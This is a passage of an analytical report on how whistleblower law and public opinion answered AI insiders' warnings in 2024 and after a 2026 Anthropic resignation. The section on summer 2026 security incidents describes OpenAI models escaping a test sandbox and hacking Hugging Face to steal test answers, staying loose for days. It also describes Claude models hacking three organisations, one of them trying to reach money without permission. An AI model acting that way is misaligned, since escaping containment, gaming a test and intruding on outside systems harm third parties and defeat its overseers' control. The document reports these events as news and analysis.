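- Any employee of a company covered by the law can report a violation of SB 53 to the authorities, and the company may not retaliate.
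- Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents can also report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law.
- The largest developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on what the company is doing about their report, and brief the board every quarter.

The first of these rules matters most for the 2024 dispute. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If one of them skipped the tests in its framework to meet a launch date, it would be breaking the law. Hilton's hypothetical employee, who could only complain to OpenAI, could now report the violation outside the company. LawAI noted in January 2026 that OpenAI was the only publicly known company to which the law's heaviest duties applied.

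### Kokotajlo and the other signatories

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 as a little-known researcher who had put nearly $2 million of equity at risk. A year later he was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company automates its own research and loses control of the AI it produces. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, he now heads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario.

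*AI 2027* reached people in power. Vice-President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Assembly staff analysing SB 53 cited it, along with a forecast by Anthropic's Amodei, in a footnote on how soon AI might match people at almost all mental tasks.

It is harder to say how much the scenario owed to the events of 2024. Kokotajlo had been publishing forecasts about AI since before he joined OpenAI, so he might have written it anyway. By 2025, even former employees who had signed OpenAI's exit papers were mostly free to criticise the company. But his refusal to sign had made him known and gave readers reason to believe he was not writing for money. This is the strongest argument that the 2024 warnings had a delayed effect on the public debate about AI, as distinct from the law.

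YouGov's polls don't show whether the scenario also moved public opinion. Concern about extinction rose between the polls of March and June 2025, and *AI 2027* came out in that period. But the rise is only just larger than the margin of error for comparing the two polls, and much else happened in those months.

None of the other signatories, including Saunders, seems to have become nearly as prominent. Nanda stayed at Google DeepMind. The right-to-warn letter may have encouraged later ones, including the much larger employee letter of July 2026, but open letters were already common in the field in 2023.

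Wiener's career is even weaker evidence. He announced his campaign for the House of Representatives in October 2025, as did Alex Bores, who wrote a similar bill in New York. Wiener had already passed more than 100 state laws on many subjects, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, and a politician with that record might well have run for Congress regardless of what happened at OpenAI.

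### Less than the signatories asked for

The signatories wanted employees to be free to go to the public if other channels failed. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so its new protections would not cover an employee who gave a confidential document to a newspaper. Grassley's bill also mainly covers reports to government and the employer.

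Between July and September 2025, before SB 53 reached Newsom, legislators dropped contractors from its whistleblower protections, removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Contractors matter because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* blamed late bargaining with industry and reported that the expert group had recommended covering contractors and third parties. The experts were more cautious, writing that broader coverage might make companies more accountable but would also cost more.

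The remaining protections are hard to use. A "catastrophic risk" must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, and the law counts only certain causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes control. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would seem not to qualify, while New York protects people who report significant harm to one person. It is also unclear which employees are "responsible" for the relevant risks, so a worried engineer might need a lawyer to find out whether the law applies. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicted that these qualifications would make lawsuits long and expensive. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue.

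Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation. Harm to children from a chatbot would probably not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so for protection she would have needed to show that she had reported a breach of some law.

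SB 53 could also soon lose some of its force. In 2026 Trahan, who had written to Altman with Warren in 2024, drafted a federal AI framework with the Republican Jay Obernolte, who had been due to lead the House version of Grassley's bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state AI laws for three years. How much of SB 53 would survive depends on the framework's final wording.

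### Influence without public concern

Even read generously, this record does not show that concern revived. The people who responded were senators, their staff, lawyers and a few legislators, and they mostly cited documents and newspaper articles. Congress and California could have done all this without public attention, and the polls suggest that is roughly what happened. Transformer expected AI to matter in Wiener's and Bores's campaigns "whether or not it registers much with the public", because rich supporters on both sides cared about it.

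SB 53 is also designed to keep warnings quiet. Whistleblowers' reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send legislators an annual summary that combines the reports and omits names. An employee could therefore stop a dangerous release without any voter hearing about it. The first summary may give an official count of how many insiders have something to report, which nobody could establish in 2024.

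The 2023 extinction statement drew enormous attention but asked for no particular law, while the right-to-warn letter drew little attention and got some of what it asked for. A poll showing flat concern in December 2024 is therefore good evidence that the letter did not frighten people, but poor evidence that it failed.

### What would have happened anyway

Some of these reforms were under way before anyone resigned. Grassley told Altman that he had been warning about restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade. Warren and Trahan pointed to earlier whistleblower bills on Covid-19, consumer protection and securities. SB 1047 already had a whistleblower section that legislators could expand in June 2024. The European Union's AI Act relies on a general whistleblower directive, so European lawmakers already had the idea before the OpenAI scandal.

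The events of 2024 probably made the case for protecting AI workers more concrete, because they gave lawmakers a named person, a sum of money and a contract to point to. Bullock and Arnold (2025) opened their case for whistleblower legislation with OpenAI's exit agreements and the letter, and Sayidali and colleagues opened theirs with Kokotajlo's choice. Without those examples, Congress might still have considered protecting AI workers, but probably later and with less Republican support.

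Newer events are becoming the main examples of why the law needs to change. Sayidali and colleagues also described an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They concluded that it was unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told the government. If Congress passes Grassley's amendment, it will be hard to separate the influence of the 2024 letter from that of the breach.

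## How the explanations fare against the 2026 resignation that did spread

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning much like those of 2024, and his post drew more than 100 million views within days. Reasons for the 2024 warnings fading are easy to find in hindsight, but accounting for this difference is harder. A good explanation should also point to something that had changed by 2026.

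### What Coxon and his colleagues said

Jacob Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

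His bluntest claim was that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that senior people who sounded measured in the press had privately told him they were afraid.

Coxon published no documents and alleged no specific breach of the rules. He told Marcus that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he expected people under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have vested, so he argued that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned equity in OpenAI.

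Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees tended to be the most worried. Joe Benton, an Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

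Hubinger's estimate was not unusual. Nolan pointed out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Hinton had been giving odds of 10% to 20%.

Politicians of both parties responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. A week later, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until Congress had set rules, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Sanders was already working on legislation before Coxon resigned, so the resignation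 explains when politicians reacted better than it explains what they said.

The companies' leaders also spoke up. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, reported that Amodei publicly called for "pacing at the frontier" and that Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns.

### What pollsters found afterwards

Five polls from the following month measured what Americans thought after the warning had spread. Public First ran one for Politico, and Common Dreams reported its main result. The others are CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll in Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

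| Poll, 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, 13–15 September | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 46% high or moderate, 15% small, 7% none |
| CBS News, published 18 September | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
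| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | AI's effect on daily life | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The wording partly explains why the results on extinction look dramatic. "Could potentially threaten" is easy to agree with, and in August 2023 about three-quarters of Americans in both parties had already told YouGov that AI could someday threaten humanity's existence. Quinnipiac's 73% is not clear evidence of a rise. Public First asked the harder question of how large the risk is, and nearly one in five people thought the worst was almost certain. But it polled in the same week as the headlines, when people were most likely to repeat what they had just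 heard.

Answers to questions that had been asked before changed very little. The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since the series began in March. Each poll had a three-point margin of error, so the margin for the difference is about 4.2 points and the rise could be chance. Quinnipiac's figure slipped from 55% in March to 53%. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported that 63% held that view in February, with 16% choosing "not sure". Nearly all of AP-NORC's respondents chose an answer, which ought to have raised the "too fast" share, yet it was only 64%. YouGov (2026) had found 71% on a similar question in May.

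In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Quinnipiac found that 47% wanted companies to slow down development of powerful AI, while 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News also found that more people wanted to slow development than stop it.

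Americans also remained more worried about people using AI to do harm (52% in a Quinnipiac poll) than about autonomous AI agents (33%). Coxon and Hubinger were mostly warning about autonomous agents.

So the resignation drew a lot of attention but had little or no effect on general attitudes to AI, which had already soured. Fear of extinction may have risen, though it had been climbing in YouGov's tracker since 2025.

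### Whether it was a sustained wave

The breadth test is the easiest of the three for Coxon's warning to pass. He gave interviews on the day he posted, leading news organisations put him in their headlines, and the country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously, according to Garfinkle. No warning in 2024 spread as far outside the technology press.

It probably passes on duration too, though the evidence is thinner. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #81* on 15 September that public attention to AI risk had surged since the post and that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown had added to it. Three of the five later editions listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* up to late November led with political developments, including an October agreement between six AI companies and the White House. But its writers campaign on AI risk,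 so they would have found something to lead with in a quiet autumn too. A count of news articles or searches would be better evidence. Also, less than three months had passed by early December, and the 2023 surge lasted about twice as long before it began to fade.

Much of what kept the subject in the news also had little to do with Coxon. The midterm elections fell on 3 November, the newsletter reported more AI-driven cyberattacks in October, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

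The result of the political test depends on how much of the response his post caused. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in late September, but Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* had reported in early August that they were planning talks for September. It also covered two House bills introduced before the resignation, one to let the government suspend dangerous models and another to require that developers be able to shut their systems down. The senators' statements and Sanders's briefing are better evidence of the post's effect, and they satisfy the looser version of the test, in which politicians formally take up the subject. Newsletter headlines also reported that the midterms favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, though voters had other reasons to want it, such as jobs and electricity bills. President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

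The concern reached senators and pop singers but evidently did not deter investors. On 19 November, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share offering on record (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). The day before, the Center for AI Safety had released a statement on the company's risk-taking, which more than 1,000 people signed, including Nobel laureates.

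By these tests, the autumn of 2026 looks like the start of a sustained wave, and certainly more than a one- or two-week spike.

### Four warnings compared

Lichtenberg compared Coxon's post with three earlier warnings from inside the AI companies. Leike's May 2024 thread had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the third warning, a letter of 28 July 2026 titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan put the number at more than 1,300 by September.

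| Warning | Wording | Seniority | Confirmation by colleagues | Recent AI incidents | Public mood | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Safety had lost out to "shiny products" | Co-led the superalignment team | Praise from a serving researcher | None comparable | Fear of extinction falling | Letters from members of Congress that summer |
| Sharma, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | Member of a safety team | None prominent | None of the escapes yet | Turning against data centres | Little |
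| Staff letter, July 2026 | Asked for tools to pace automated AI development | Included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist | Over 1,100 signed together | OpenAI's models had just hacked a company | Protests in 42 states | New bills, but not clearly because of the letter |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI "could kill us all" this decade | Four months at Anthropic | Three serving safety researchers | Several, at two companies | Most opposed to local data centres | Senators of both parties within two days |

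By the time Marcus interviewed him, Coxon's post had over 115 million views, almost 19 times as many as Leike's and over a hundred times as many as Sharma's. These comparisons are rough. X counts each time it displays a post, whether or not anyone reads it, and can count the same person several times. The Associated Press therefore overstated the post's reach when it reported that it had reached 100 million "people" overnight. X has also changed how it recommends posts since 2024, which could have inflated later counts. But Sharma posted only seven months before Coxon, and platform changes in that time are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

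Lichtenberg overstated the similarity in calling Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Leike wrote mostly about priorities and computing power at OpenAI and mentioned danger in general terms. Coxon named the outcome, everyone's death, and gave a date.

Seniority did not determine which warnings spread. Coxon was the most junior person in the table, and some of the most senior people in the industry backed the July letter. Hinton's Nobel Prize likewise did little to spread his warning in 2024.

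The July letter is the most useful comparison because it came only six weeks earlier, when OpenAI's models had already hacked another company and people across the country were already protesting against data centres. The remaining differences are that Coxon was one person who had given up a job, that he used plain words about death, and that a serving head of safety research attached a number to them. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools", which is closer in tone to the right-to-warn letter than to Coxon's words. Nobody has published a view count for the letter to compare with his.

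Four cases are too few to separate the effects of six features, and other things changed in those six weeks. Anthropic found a fourth incident in September, and days before Coxon posted, OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, said AI was entering a frightening phase.

### Why people thought it spread

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, had prepared the audience. Three trackers dated the change in opinion to February and March 2026, when an even three-way split became majority opposition. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. At least 71% opposed having one nearby, more than opposed a nuclear plant. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the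 first three months of the year. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to restrict it.

Anger about electricity bills does not by itself make people believe that AI could cause human extinction. It more likely made them readier to distrust AI companies and let politicians criticise those companies without losing votes. A Quinnipiac poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Data centres were barely a public issue in May 2024, so this explanation fits well with the 2026 resignation spreading when Leike's did not. But it is a poor explanation for why the July letter did not spread, since the letter came ten days after 142 protests against data centres took place on a single day.

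The summer's security incidents gave people something more closely related to Coxon's claim. On 16 July the hosting company Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out. The Center for AI Safety described what happened:

1. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, and had removed their usual guardrails.
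2. On one test the models looked for an existing solution instead of working one out.
3. They broke out of the sandbox, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. Nobody had told them to.
4. They remained loose for several days before OpenAI realised.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its Claude models had hacked into three organisations, the earliest in April. One model had tried to access money without permission. Coxon told Wired that such incidents helped prompt him to speak out, though he thought the problem was broader, as Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

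It is debatable what the incidents prove about extinction. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that they were "generally" security incidents, which better security practices could address. Anthropic at first blamed faulty test setups that had left its models connected to the internet. In September, after the fourth incident, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. The dispute probably mattered less to readers without a technical background than the fact that an AI had broken out and done something criminal.

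Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* offered two more reasons. Within a year, AI had become much more autonomous and much better at hacking and speeding up AI research, so the scenarios behind the old estimates no longer seemed remote. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI was briefing reporters about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. Axios also thought Hubinger's backing made the warning "vastly more explosive". Insiders may use a figure like 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty, but most people hear it as they would if an aircraft maker's head of safety said it just before take-off.

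Hubinger's support also made the warning harder to dismiss as one young man's opinion. Some critics still called it hype, since Anthropic was weeks from a share sale and frightening claims can make a product sound powerful. The investor Azeem Azhar, quoted in SiliconANGLE, suggested that if Anthropic meant it, the risk should appear in the documents it filed for the sale.

A less flattering explanation is chance. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for what happens when people find a belief, true or false, more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. In a related process, an information cascade, people see that many others have endorsed something and sensibly copy them without weighing the evidence themselves. Lichtenberg noted that arbitrary events often set off such cascades, for instance when an early post happens to reach some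 threshold of visibility because of its timing or because a large account shared it.

On this account, the same words from Coxon might have gone unnoticed a month earlier. That is plausible, but the same could be said of any post that spread, and one case cannot test it. A cascade also needs receptive people, so chance may explain why Coxon's post spread and why it happened in September, while the incidents and the public mood may explain why it happened in 2026. The polls suggest that the cascade, if there was one, spread awareness of the claim more than it changed people's general view of AI.

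### What the five views predict

If people ignored Leike because they took his warning for a quarrel inside OpenAI, a warning that doesn't look like an internal dispute should spread further. Coxon's warning fits this prediction, since he accused two rival companies, had no dispute about his contract, and praised his colleagues' understanding of the danger. But the July letter, with signatories from several companies, didn't look like an internal dispute either, and Lichtenberg counts it among the warnings that failed to spread widely. Being free of office politics seems to help a warning spread, but it isn't enough on its own.

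The 2026 resignation shows that a warning can spread without inside evidence. Coxon had no more documents than Kokotajlo, and his claims about what senior people said in private were as hard to check. The explanation that the 2024 insiders showed the public no danger is still well supported in a weaker form, in which the public needs to have seen a danger but can learn of it from another source. By September 2026 the companies themselves had disclosed one. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, explained Coxon's resignation to Associated Press readers by describing the summer's break-ins. A reporter writing about Leike had no comparable events to describe.

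Coxon's success counts against the claim that safety advocates discredited themselves by exaggerating. His words were about as alarming as possible, and they spread further than any of the careful ones. Someone who holds this view could answer that the incidents had restored the advocates' credibility, but that concedes that events matter more than tone. The industry explanation fits the 2026 resignation better. Its strongest version was that chief executives stopped joining in the warnings in 2024. They joined in again in 2026, and attention returned. Altman's warning came shortly before Coxon's post and Amodei's call for pacing came after it, so the executives were partly responding to the renewed attention as well as adding to it.

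One explanation is that attention fades when a danger is distant. If so, competing news should have hurt Coxon, but his warning spread, much as those of 2023 had, while CBS News was running live updates on a war with Iran and the midterms were eight weeks away. Its spread also contradicts the strict version of this explanation, in which people will not engage with extinction at all, the theme that came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test. But the danger was also less distant than before, since models had already escaped and Coxon spoke of the end of the decade. A milder version, in which people respond once they can picture the danger, therefore fits 2026 as well as it fits 2024.

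Downs's cycle is harder to judge. If the public can discover a problem only once, a claim from 2023 should have been old news. But Axios described millions of people learning that week that AI researchers calculate the odds of extinction, which suggests that many had missed the claim in 2023 or had since forgotten it. Downs allowed for interest to return occasionally, so this case cannot refute him.

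The last explanation is that the warnings of 2024 worked slowly and out of sight. If so, Coxon should have benefited from what the earlier insiders won. The new whistleblower laws did not help him much, since California's SB 53 does not cover public posts like his and he revealed nothing that looked confidential. The change to OpenAI's exit agreements may have helped him more. He still had equity in the company when he said publicly that it was gambling with people's lives, which would have been risky under the terms OpenAI used until May 2024. He may never have thought about the old terms, which is roughly what Kokotajlo and the others had wanted for the people who came after them.
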